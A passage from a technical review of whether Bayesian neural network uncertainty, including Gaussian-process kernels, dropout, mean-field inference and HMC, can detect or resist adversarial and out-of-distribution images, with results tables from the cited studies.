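D'Angelo and Henning then split the MNIST digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), trained on 1,000 images of one pair at a time, and used the GP's standard deviation to detect images from outside that pair. The outliers were either the other digits or images from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The score is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher uncertainty than a random valid test image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

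| Kernel | Lengthscale | Test accuracy | Score against other digits | Score against clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF | 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF | 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Cosine, $\sigma_w^2$ = 100 | 2.8 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |
| Cosine, $\sigma_w^2$ = 10 | 8.9 | 99.48% | 0.885 | 0.988 |
| Cosine, $\sigma_w^2$ = 1 | 28 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
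| ReLU | – | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel had looked unsuitable in two dimensions, but it detected clothing better than any RBF kernel and other digits about as well. The cosine networks, whose lengthscales come from the formula above, scored similarly to RBF kernels with similar lengthscales.

The RBF kernel is weak here because it measures distance pixel by pixel. By that measure, some outliers were closer to the training images than some valid test images were. With a short lengthscale, the model was uncertain about valid digits, and with a long one it was certain about some outliers. With this training set, no lengthscale avoided both problems. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that a distance measure reflecting similarity between images might do better.

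The ReLU kernel can score well without its uncertainty singling out real digits. D'Angelo and Henning took planes through the image space, each containing two training images and one other image, and searched each plane for the point with the lowest uncertainty. These points barely looked like digits. One valid test digit also had much higher uncertainty than one of the clothing images. An attacker searches for such exceptions, and an average over ordinary outliers gives little information about how many there are.

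D'Angelo and Henning propose drawing samples from the regions where the model is certain and checking that they resemble the data. This test is stricter than choosing outliers and checking that the model is uncertain about them. Salvatore and colleagues later did something similar with the confident regions of ordinary networks.

### Priors that imitate a chosen GP

If the RBF kernel is desirable, one could choose the prior over a network's weights so that its functions behave like draws from an RBF GP. The choice of prior has a large effect. In a one-dimensional example, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two priors, only one of which shrinks the variance of the weights as the layer gets wider. The network fitted the data well with either prior, but its uncertainty away from the data was vastly different.

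The ridgelet prior, published by Takuo Matsubara, Chris Oates and François-Xavier Briol in 2021, is a prior over weights that matches a given GP more closely as the network grows. But the user has to specify in advance the region of inputs where the match should hold, and D'Angelo and Henning's plots show that outside this region the functions no longer look like draws from the GP. Other methods of this kind have the same limitation. D'Angelo and Henning compare it to training on outliers, which also requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar inputs to prepare for.

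For images, the region could in principle be the whole space of valid pixel values, which is bounded. But this space is hard to cover, because numerical methods enforce the match only on a finite set of sample points. For MNIST, the corners of the space alone, where every pixel is either black or white, number $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$.

### When better generalisation removes the uncertainty

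D'Angelo and Henning also argue that high uncertainty away from the data can conflict with good generalisation. They trained two GPs on 35 noisy points from a sine wave, one with an RBF kernel and one with a periodic kernel. The periodic GP had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), and the training data were more probable under its prior. But its uncertainty stayed low arbitrarily far from the data. Its kernel gives function values a correlation of exactly 1 when their inputs are a whole number of periods apart, so every distant input has a counterpart among the training inputs.

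This is less of a problem for Gal and Smith than it may seem. In their terms, shifting an input by one period is a transformation that never changes the label, so the shifted inputs belong to the enlarged training set and the model should be confident there. The danger is building in a symmetry that does not hold everywhere. For example, a ReLU network without biases has a built-in assumption that changing an image's brightness never changes its class. This is sensible for modest changes but wrong for an image dimmed to black. Training cannot correct such an assumption if the data contain no examples where it fails.

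### Can more data remove the uncertainty far away?

Two papers from 2026 give opposite answers, for different priors. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies networks with one hidden ReLU layer, no biases, and more units than they need, so many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, replacing a unit with two copies, one with all its incoming and outgoing weights multiplied by $\sqrt{0.3}$ and the other with all of them multiplied by $\sqrt{0.7}$, leaves the function unchanged, because the copies contribute 30% and 70% of the original unit's output.

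The weights therefore remain uncertain even with unlimited data, but the variance of the prediction vanishes at every input once the data have identified the function. In this setting, a wide posterior over weights is not evidence that the networks disagree about an altered image. Mutual information correctly excludes this kind of weight uncertainty, because it changes no predictions. However, Rügamer's result requires the inputs to fill a region of the full input space. If images lie on a thin surface, as the cancellation argument assumes, the networks can still differ off that surface.

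At the other extreme, Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructed priors for which no amount of data from the training distribution reduces the uncertainty outside it. The simplest example has two possible inputs. All the training data come from the first, where labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit decides the label at the second. The epistemic uncertainty at the second input stays at 1 bit however many examples we collect at the first, but a single label from the second removes it.

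Young also built a GP version with two candidate kernels that are identical where the data lie but differ in vertical scale elsewhere. As the training set grew from 2 to 32 points, the label uncertainty from not knowing which kernel was right increased slightly, from 0.017 to 0.021 bits.

A Bayesian defence needs the kind of uncertainty that Young's examples show away from the data. They have it because the prior treats the function's behaviour outside the data separately from its behaviour on the data. Under Rügamer's conditions, however, the same weights determine the function everywhere, so learning it in one region also determines it in all the others.

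### Gal and Smith's condition on the kernel

This is all consistent with the theorem, because Gal and Smith assumed that uncertainty rises fast enough and warned that some GPs would not meet this condition. A ReLU GP that is confident about a black image does not meet it, so the theorem does not cover that GP.

The evidence counts against Gal and Smith's more specific statement that researchers had also observed uncertainty to rise far from the data in deep ReLU BNNs. Their HMC experiment suggests that it can rise, but they mapped uncertainty only over images that their decoder had produced from points on a plane. Those images do not include the dimmed digits or distant inputs on which ReLU kernels fail. The theory of these kernels gives no reason to expect uncertainty to rise in every direction.

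Their definition also requires the kernel to build in the symmetries of the data, which an RBF kernel on pixels does not do. In practice, that would probably mean measuring distance between learned features instead of pixels. The uncertainty would then be only as reliable as the features. If an attacker can alter a 7 so that its features match those of a 1, the kernel will treat it as similar to the training 1s, and exact Bayesian inference will give the wrong answer with high confidence.

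## Can a model reject perturbed inputs and still accept new natural ones?

A look-up table that recognises only exact copies of its training images has no adversarial examples, because it returns "don't know" for everything else. It is also useless, since two people never write a 7 in exactly the same way. A defence that rejects inputs must therefore also be judged on coverage, the share of valid new inputs that the model classifies with confidence. It is hard to accept most new images while rejecting the altered copies that an attacker makes from them.

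### What coverage requires

This is why Gal and Smith included invariance among their conditions. For full coverage, every valid input has to be a transformed copy of some training input, and the model has to treat the two alike. If the model lacks even one of the data's invariances, such as invariance to slant, it may reject a slanted 7 when all the training 7s were upright.

Nobody can list all the invariances of photographs, so Gal and Smith suggest estimating coverage from test accuracy. A model that never errs on valid inputs must give an image and its transformed copy the same label, so it must have captured the invariance. They take a dropout network's accuracy of over 99% on MNIST as evidence of high coverage.

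Accuracy depends only on which class the model gives the highest probability. A model that gave the right digit a probability of 0.6 on every image would have an accuracy of 100%, but with a threshold of 0.9 it would reject every image, so its coverage would be zero. Lowering the threshold would raise coverage, but the model would also accept more altered images. Coverage and robustness therefore have to be measured on the same model at the same threshold.

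### How far new images lie from the training data

Let $D(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to its nearest training image. If an attacker changes $x$ by at most $\eta$, the distance to any training image also changes by at most $\eta$, so

$$|D(x + \delta) - D(x)| \le \eta \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|\delta\| \le \eta$$

Suppose a rule accepts an image $x$ if $D(x)$ is at most $t$. If $D(x)$ is below $t - \eta$, the rule also accepts every alteration of $x$, so it can reject alterations only of images that were already within $\eta$ of the threshold. If $D$ varies between natural images by much more than $\eta$, no threshold can accept most natural images and also reject most alterations.

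Published figures give a lower bound on $D$ for many test images. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, measured the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of a different class, and how often the nearest-neighbour rule is right. When that rule is wrong, the nearest training image belongs to another class, so it is at least that smallest distance away.

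| Dataset and norm | Usual attack limit | Closest test and training images of different classes | Test images that the nearest-neighbour rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.812 | 21.1% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | up to 8.4 | 2.775 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.220 | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | up to 1.74 | 2.836 | 64.5% |

On CIFAR-10, at least 64.5% of test images are therefore at an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 or more from every training image, while the attacker can move an image by at most 1.74. In the ℓ∞ norm, at least 81.8% are seven times the attack limit away from every training image. The true distances are probably larger, because these bounds rely on the closest pair in the dataset.

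The attacker also rarely needs the largest change allowed. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), an average ℓ2 change of 0.21 is enough to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. In 3,072 dimensions, such a change is likely to be almost perpendicular to the direction to the nearest training image. If that image is 2.836 away, the distance grows only to $\sqrt{2.836^2 + 0.21^2} \approx 2.844$, so pixel distance is almost useless for telling the altered photograph from the original.

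Perturbed inputs are easier to reject on MNIST, because the attacker's ℓ2 limit is larger than the distance between some images of different digits. An attack that uses most of this limit may move an image far from the training data. Encouraging results for uncertainty on MNIST may therefore not hold for photographs.

The large limit also has a drawback. The Lipschitz guarantee calculated earlier covers the full 8.4 only if images of different digits are at least 10.5 apart, but the closest such pair in the MNIST training set is 2.4 apart.

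### The same limit for a Gaussian process

A GP's uncertainty is subtler than a threshold on distance, but it cannot rise arbitrarily fast either. Take an RBF kernel with a prior variance of 1. Under the prior, the difference between the function's values at $x$ and $x + \delta$ has a variance of

$$2\left(1 - e^{-\eta^2/2\ell^2}\right) \le \frac{\eta^2}{\ell^2}$$

where $\eta$ is now the exact size of the change. Training data can only reduce this variance. The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, so the GP's standard deviation at the altered image exceeds that at the original by at most $\eta/\ell$. With a lengthscale of 10, the CIFAR-10 attacker's full 1.74 raises it by at most 0.17.

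A shorter lengthscale allows a faster rise, but it makes the GP uncertain about natural images. With a lengthscale of 1.74, the confident radius calculated earlier means that a training image with an observed value of 3 gives confident predictions only up to a distance of 2.4. At least 64.5% of CIFAR-10 test images are further than that from every training image. Several neighbours together can extend the confident region, but the nearest neighbour of each of these images belongs to the wrong class.

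### Smoothness can look like doubt

A GP with a long lengthscale may still resist small perturbations, because its functions barely change over short distances. With a lengthscale of 5, the values at two inputs 0.21 apart have a prior correlation of 0.999. If the GP classifies the original correctly by a comfortable margin, it will almost certainly classify the altered copy the same way, with nearly the same uncertainty. This resistance comes from smoothness, so a single smooth function would work as well as a Bayesian average.

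Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that smoothness can be enough. Suppose that valid images of two classes, $X^+$ and $X^-$, are always at least $2r$ apart, and define

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, X^-) - \mathrm{dist}(x, X^+)}{2r}$$

For a valid image of the positive class, the second distance is zero and the first is at least $2r$, so $f$ is at least 1. Moving the image by $\eta$ changes each distance by at most $\eta$, so $f$ changes by at most $\eta/r$ and stays positive whenever $\eta < r$. This classifier is accurate and robust, and it never rejects an input.

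The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so $r = 0.106$, more than three times the usual perturbation limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on such datasets. But their classifier requires the distance from an input to the set of all valid images of each class. With only the training images, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which correctly classifies just 18% of CIFAR-10 test images in this norm.

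Park and colleagues respond that classes must also be compact. They prove that the nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors if every two images of the same class are closer together than any two images of different classes. This condition is much stricter than necessary. MNIST violates it badly in the ℓ2 norm, with some images of the same digit about 16 apart, but the rule still classifies 96.9% of test images correctly.

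An experimenter has to measure a model's uncertainty as well as its accuracy to find out whether smoothness or uncertainty protects it from attack. If an attack doesn't change the predicted label and barely changes the uncertainty, the result is not evidence for Gal and Smith's argument.

### How many training balls cover the data?

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) calculated how many training points are needed to cover a data surface with balls. In one example, each of two classes fills a square with sides of 20, and the squares are parallel and 2 apart. With balls of radius 1, a 15 × 15 grid covers each square, so 450 training points are enough for both. Similar grids need 1,682 points for radius 0.5 and 6,498 for radius 0.25.

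In general, the number of grid points for a flat $k$-dimensional surface with sides of length $s$ and balls of radius $\delta$ is about

$$\left(\frac{s\sqrt{k}}{2\delta}\right)^k$$

Halving the radius multiplies the number of points by $2^k$. With $s = 20$ and $\delta = 1$, the formula gives about 200 points for $k = 2$ and about $10^{15}$ for $k = 10$. Salvatore and colleagues measured a dimension of roughly ten for natural images of a single class. Real images may have a different ratio of $s$ to $\delta$, but the number of points would still grow exponentially with $k$.

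In the flat example, each built-in invariance to a continuous transformation, such as a shift in one direction, can remove one dimension that the training data would otherwise have to cover. Reducing $k$ from 10 to 6 cuts the number of points needed from $10^{15}$ to about 200 million.

Allowing rejection also shrinks the region a model has to cover. A classifier that must always answer has to be right at every point the attacker can reach, which means a thick layer around the data surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved a lower bound on the number of balls needed to cover this layer. For one of their squares in 784 dimensions, with a layer reaching a distance of 1 from the square, the bound is about 50,000 balls of radius 1, compared with 225 for the square itself. A model that may answer "don't know" needs to cover only the square. The 225 balls fill less than 0.5% of the layer, and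 the model can reject the rest.

A model can also generalise by extending each training label well beyond a ball, as the nearest-neighbour rule does. On the two squares, this rule resisted every attack with only 450 training points. Neural networks trained on attacked images stayed vulnerable even with 6,498 points.

On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also designed an attack specifically for the nearest-neighbour rule. It succeeded, but the altered images began to look like the digits the rule predicted. A network trained to resist attacks did not change its predictions. It gave one image a 0.91 probability of being a 0, although Khoury and Hadfield-Menell judged that most people would call it an 8.

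### Invariances that are too broad

That network kept the old label after the true class had changed, which is the opposite of the usual error. Jacobsen and colleagues introduced these invariance-based adversarial examples in 2019. Their definition covers changes of any size that alter the true class but not the output of one of the network's inner layers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) instead covers changes within a size limit that alter the true class but not the predicted class.

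Tramèr and colleagues made some of these examples automatically. They took an MNIST digit, looked for the most similar image of another digit after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it. They also altered some digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results. With the usual MNIST limit of 0.3 per pixel, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 21% of the automatic examples and 26% of the handmade ones. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Perturbations within the usual limit can therefore change an image's true class.

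One tested model was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatic examples, but agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade examples. The guarantee was correct, but the original label was no longer right for many of these images.

A better distance measure would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as the original classification task. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, the nearest-neighbour rule would classify every image correctly, given one labelled example of each class.

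Gal and Smith's theorem avoids invariance errors by assumption, since its transformations never change the label. In practice, the designer has to choose the invariances, and a BNN gives no warning if one is too broad. Suppose that every network in the posterior ignores a transformation $T$, so that

$$p(y \mid T(x), w) = p(y \mid x, w) \quad \text{for every } w$$

The averaged prediction and the mutual information are then the same at $T(x)$ as at $x$. A model with built-in invariance to all rotations, trained on 6s but no 9s, will classify an upside-down 6, which most people would read as a 9, as confidently as the original. The periodic kernel discussed earlier carries the same risk.

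A model with too few invariances therefore accepts fewer new natural inputs, and one with too many makes confident errors that more posterior sampling cannot reveal. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding shifted and rotated images to the training data made robust models agree with people more often, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse on these examples than an ordinary network.

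### A good detector implies a good classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that rejecting altered images is closely related to classifying them correctly, though many researchers have assumed that rejecting them is easier. A detector here is any classifier that can also reject an input, such as a BNN that rejects every image for which no class has a probability above 0.9.

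A detector is robust at a natural image $x$ up to distance $\varepsilon$ if it accepts $x$ with the correct label, and if it either rejects or correctly classifies every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a distance, not Gal and Smith's probability threshold.) From any such detector we can build a classifier that always answers. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

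1. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, return the detector's label.
2. Otherwise, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

**If the detector is robust at $x$ up to distance $\varepsilon$, this classifier is correct for every $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$.**

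The proof is short. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

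The detector accepts $x'$, and $x'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so its label must be correct.

The proof needs coverage, because the search might find nothing if the detector rejected $x$. A look-up table therefore does not lead to a robust classifier. The factor of two is unavoidable. If two classes are 0.3 apart, as on the spheres, a detector can reject everything between them and be robust up to almost 0.3. A classifier has to draw a boundary in the gap, so it cannot be robust beyond 0.15 for both classes.

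Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust up to $\varepsilon$ by rejecting an image if any other image within $\varepsilon/2$ gets a different label. Tramèr states this for any distance measure, but the proof uses a point halfway between two images, which does not always exist. For example, if distance is the number of changed pixels, two images that differ in one pixel have no halfway point.

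### What published detectors would imply

Tramèr applied the first construction to 14 published detectors. In 12 cases, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1.45. The best existing classifier reached 30% at that size.

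Another detector, tested on MNIST, reportedly had a robust accuracy of at least 74% against changes of up to 8.9. This limit is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore replace one digit with another, which no detector could be expected to notice.

The usual explanation is weak testing. Most of the detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, none designed for the detector itself, and later attacks broke several of them. The comparison shows how large an advance each result would have been, but it doesn't prove that any particular one is wrong.

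The same check applies to BNNs. Suppose a BNN accepted and correctly labelled 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, and made no confident errors within 8/255 of them. The search would then give a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best figure Tramèr cites for a classifier trained without extra data is about 79%. Using uncertainty to reject inputs therefore doesn't easily avoid the difficulty of robust classification.

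The reduction ignores computing time, though. For a neural network, searching a ball for an accepted image is a hard optimisation problem, and an approximate search may miss the only accepted images. An efficient detector could therefore exist even if every equally robust classifier were too slow to use. Tramèr doubts that this explains the published results, because the construction needs no extra training data, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. Tramèr bases this judgement on experience and simple models. However, researchers have shown that for some artificial tasks, robust classification is possible in principle but computationally hard.

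The reduction also applies only to altered copies of natural images. A garbage image may have no natural image within $\varepsilon/2$, so a model that reliably rejects garbage need not lead to a robust classifier. Rejection could still be much easier than classification for garbage images, which are half of Gal and Smith's definition.

### When abstention comes with a guarantee

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that a model can make few errors on arbitrary inputs and still accept most natural ones. Their simplest example is a line on which class 1 fills an unknown interval. Suppose the training data contain class 1 at positions 2 and 5, and class 0 at positions 0 and 8. Everything between 2 and 5 must be class 1, and everything below 0 or above 8 must be class 0. The data don't determine the labels between 0 and 2 or between 5 and 8, so a model that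 rejects inputs in those gaps makes no errors.

The general method resembles Bayesian disagreement. The learner first trains a classifier $h$, then looks for another that agrees with $h$ on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. A BNN averages over many functions that fit the data, whereas this method searches for the one that disagrees most with $h$.

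With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, the error rate on the test inputs plus the rejection rate on natural inputs is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. For $d = 100$ and a million examples, the expression is 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better.

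The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- One of the available classifiers is perfectly correct. If the best one has an error rate of 1%, no method can guarantee a combined rate much below 10%.
- The correct label of each input is the same during training and testing.
- The VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples. For large neural networks it usually is not, and the bound is then empty.
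- The learner sees a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject.

The last assumption is unusual but necessary, because an attacker who finds one input that the model misclassifies can submit it repeatedly, and a model that judges each input separately will be wrong every time. In a batch, the repeated inputs form a suspicious cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a content filter could check for such clusters once a day. A BNN that classifies one image at a time can't detect them.

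The guarantee also limits only the overall error rate. Individual errors can still occur, so it is weaker than the immunity in Gal and Smith's theorem. It does not limit how many of the attacker's inputs the model rejects. A follow-up paper, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), states that its algorithms are not robust to small perturbations, although they may abstain on the altered images instead of misclassifying them. Theorists are still refining the bounds for related settings, as in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026).

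Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, reached a less hopeful result for a two-class problem. Greater robustness reduces performance on unaltered inputs, no matter which region the designer chooses to reject. They found the same trade-off in experiments on MNIST. If a gap between the classes contained no valid inputs, the model could reject everything in it without losing performance on unaltered inputs, but it would first have to learn exactly where the gap is.

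*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies an attacker who changes a network's internal features instead of the input pixels. The attacker can move the features any distance, but only along a few randomly chosen directions. A classifier that must always answer is vulnerable to this attack because, for example, almost every straight line eventually crosses a flat decision boundary. A model that rejects anything far from the training features can be safe, because a random line in a high-dimensional space is unlikely to pass close to a training point of another class. Tramèr's reduction does not apply, since the classifier is not given the directions it would need to search. The result assumes that the classes are well separated in feature space and that the attacker cannot choose the directions, although a real attacker who follows gradients does choose them.

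## Does approximate inference keep the uncertainty the argument needs?

Gal and Smith blamed inference for the weaknesses of practical BNNs. In their view, these models generalise well enough, but approximate methods such as dropout do not make the uncertainty rise fast enough away from the data. If so, better sampling would bring real BNNs closer to the idealised one. Running an approximate method and a near-exact one on the same kind of network with the same prior would test this. A failure comes from the approximation if it disappears under near-exact inference, and from the model otherwise.

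### Holes in dropout uncertainty

Gal and Smith compared dropout with HMC on ordinary MNIST digits. As with Manifold MNIST, they mapped the mutual information over a grid of decoded images. The two methods identified broadly the same images as unfamiliar. But the dropout model had holes, patches far from the training data where its mutual information fell to zero but the HMC model's did not.

A hole is a place to look for garbage images that the model classifies with confidence. Gal and Smith turned this into an attack that needs no gradients:

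1. Compress a set of images to points on a plane and lay a grid over the plane.
2. Decode each grid point into an image and query the model's uncertainty about it.
3. Among the images with low uncertainty, take those farthest from any training point.

The model gave 76% of these images a class probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for images from a fast gradient method. The sample was only 15 images, so the difference is two or three images and could be due to chance. The holes are better evidence than the success rate, because the theorem requires high mutual information everywhere outside the training balls.

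To reduce the holes, Gal and Smith averaged several dropout models trained from different random starting points. These models can disagree where a single one has a hole. The ensemble covered some of the holes and left fewer than an ensemble of ordinary networks did.

| Test | One dropout model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: labels changed by an attack of size 0.1 | 37% | 26% |
| MNIST: labels changed by an attack of size 0.175 | 91% | 79% |
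| Cats and dogs: detection score, all attacked photos | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs: detection score, successful attacks only | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The MNIST ensemble had four models and the cats-and-dogs ensemble had five. The detection score (AUC) measures how well mutual information separates attacked photos from unaltered ones, with 0.5 being chance. Gal and Smith's text and table caption differ on whether they attacked the photos with a fast gradient method or the stronger momentum iterative method. Using an ensemble helped with detection but did little to stop the larger attack on MNIST, which still changed about four in five labels.

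### Why cheap approximations miss the gap between two clusters

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) found a structural reason for this kind of overconfidence. The paper studied dropout and mean-field Gaussian inference, a form of variational inference that gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. This independence reduces the computation needed but also limits where the uncertainty can be high.

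Take a single input $x$, with training data near −1 and 1 and nothing in between. We would like the networks to agree at −1 and 1 and disagree at 0. Consider a small network with three ReLU units, where $r(z) = \max(0, z)$:

$$f(x) = w_1\,r(x+1) + w_2\,r(x) + w_3\,r(x-1)$$

If the output weights are $a$, $-2a$ and $a$, the function is a tent with height $a$ at 0, and it is zero at −1 and 1 and everywhere beyond them. Varying $a$ gives a family of functions that agree at the data and spread out in the gap. This works only if the three weights vary together, so that their effects cancel at 1.

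Now let the weights vary independently, with variances $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. The variance of the output is

$$v_1\,r(x+1)^2 + v_2\,r(x)^2 + v_3\,r(x-1)^2$$

which is $v_1$ at 0 and $4v_1 + v_2$ at 1. The variance in the middle of the gap can therefore be at most a quarter of the variance at 1. If the data force the networks to agree at 1, they must agree at 0 too.

The same thing happens with any number of units. Each term is a squared hinge, which is flat and then curves upwards, so their sum cannot have a hump in the middle. Foong and colleagues proved that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs, the output variance under dropout is convex, so on a line between two points it never exceeds the larger of the variances at the ends.

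Under mean-field inference the first-layer weights vary as well, which leads to a looser bound. If the line between $p$ and $q$ passes through the origin, and $r$ is a point on it that is closer to the origin than both, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(r) \le \mathrm{Var}\,f(p) + \mathrm{Var}\,f(q)$$

Both results hold for every distribution the method could choose, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot get around them.

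These results also apply to classifiers, because they concern the output before it is turned into a probability. If the variance is 0.01 at two training inputs that satisfy the mean-field condition, it is at most 0.02 between them. When the curve $\Phi$ converts the output to a probability, the mutual information there is at most about 0.01 bits, whereas Gal and Smith's definition requires 0.47. For dropout, the problem extends to every blend of training images. For example, the variance at an equal mix of a 1 and a 7 is no higher than the larger of the variances at the two original images.

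To check that the approximation is at fault, Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in a plane. HMC and the GP corresponding to an infinitely wide network gave almost identical results, with much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout gave as little uncertainty between the clusters as at them.

### Depth helps in principle

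In theory, a second hidden layer removes this limitation. Foong and colleagues proved that both families can then match any continuous mean and any continuous variance as closely as desired on a bounded region of inputs. For the mean-field case, their construction uses one unit in the second hidden layer to represent the desired mean and another to represent the square root of the desired variance. The second unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1. The result fails at any depth if dropout is also applied to the inputs.

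Training does not find these solutions, though. On the line between the two clusters, mean-field inference and dropout often gave a standard deviation about ten times smaller than the exact GP's, and adding layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started training from a solution with the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed that uncertainty. The problem therefore comes at least partly from the objective that variational inference optimises.

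Most of this evidence comes from regression with few input dimensions. In high dimensions, an altered image rarely lies between training images, and Gal and Smith found their holes far from the data, so the theorems do not directly explain those holes. But a test on a dataset with 14 input dimensions suggests that the problem extends beyond the lines in the theorems. In each of 50 rounds, the point where a model's uncertainty was highest was added to its training data. With one hidden layer, the GP's test error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 when points were picked at random. Selecting points by uncertainty instead of at random increased the error from 0.15 to 0.94 for mean-field inference and from 0.22 to 0.69 for dropout. With mean-field inference, no points were selected from whole clusters near the centre of the data.

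Sebastian Farquhar, Smith and Gal, however, argued in 2020 that mean-field inference becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper. Foong and colleagues point out that Farquhar's group judged it by accuracy on benchmarks such as ImageNet and by its fit to HMC samples of the weights. Neither test measures uncertainty in regions without data, which the argument about adversarial examples depends on.

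### What near-exact inference costs and what it found

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 to find out what a BNN posterior looks like when compute is not a constraint. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, each using all 40,960 training images, and about an hour on 512 processors. They ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 from each. The total was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training.

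Even then, nobody can be sure that the samples represent the whole posterior. Different chains varied in nearly the same way for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, which is a good sign, but some individual weights clearly had not converged.

The next table compares HMC with methods that need less computation. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) samples by adding noise to ordinary training steps, and cyclical SGHMC adds momentum and a step size that rises and falls. The corrupted images contain noise, blur and similar damage. The last column gives the average distance between each method's predicted probabilities and HMC's on clean images, where 0 means identical predictions.

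| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 (between chains) |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.099 |

Some of these results support Gal and Smith. On clean images, single networks, ensembles and mean-field inference were all more confident than HMC, so methods that use less compute lose uncertainty. The ensemble was also closer to HMC than mean-field inference was, which fits with the benefit of averaging several dropout models.

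The accuracy on corrupted images, however, shows that more accurate inference need not make a network more robust. HMC did worse than every Bayesian method that needs less compute, and no better than a single network. Cyclical SGHMC matched HMC more closely than SGLD did, but was less robust than SGLD.

HMC was also only slightly better than the ensemble at recognising unfamiliar images. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, HMC's detection score was 0.857 and the ensemble's was 0.853. On house numbers, the scores were 0.881 and 0.853. A specialised detector without Bayesian averaging scored 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on house numbers.

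### Weights that the data never touch

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) traced the poor results on corrupted images to weights that the training data do not constrain, in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so the first-layer weights attached to them are multiplied by zero. Under an independent prior, these weights' exact posterior equals their prior. Every sampled network has random weights there, so a corruption that brightens the corners feeds random numbers into the next layer.

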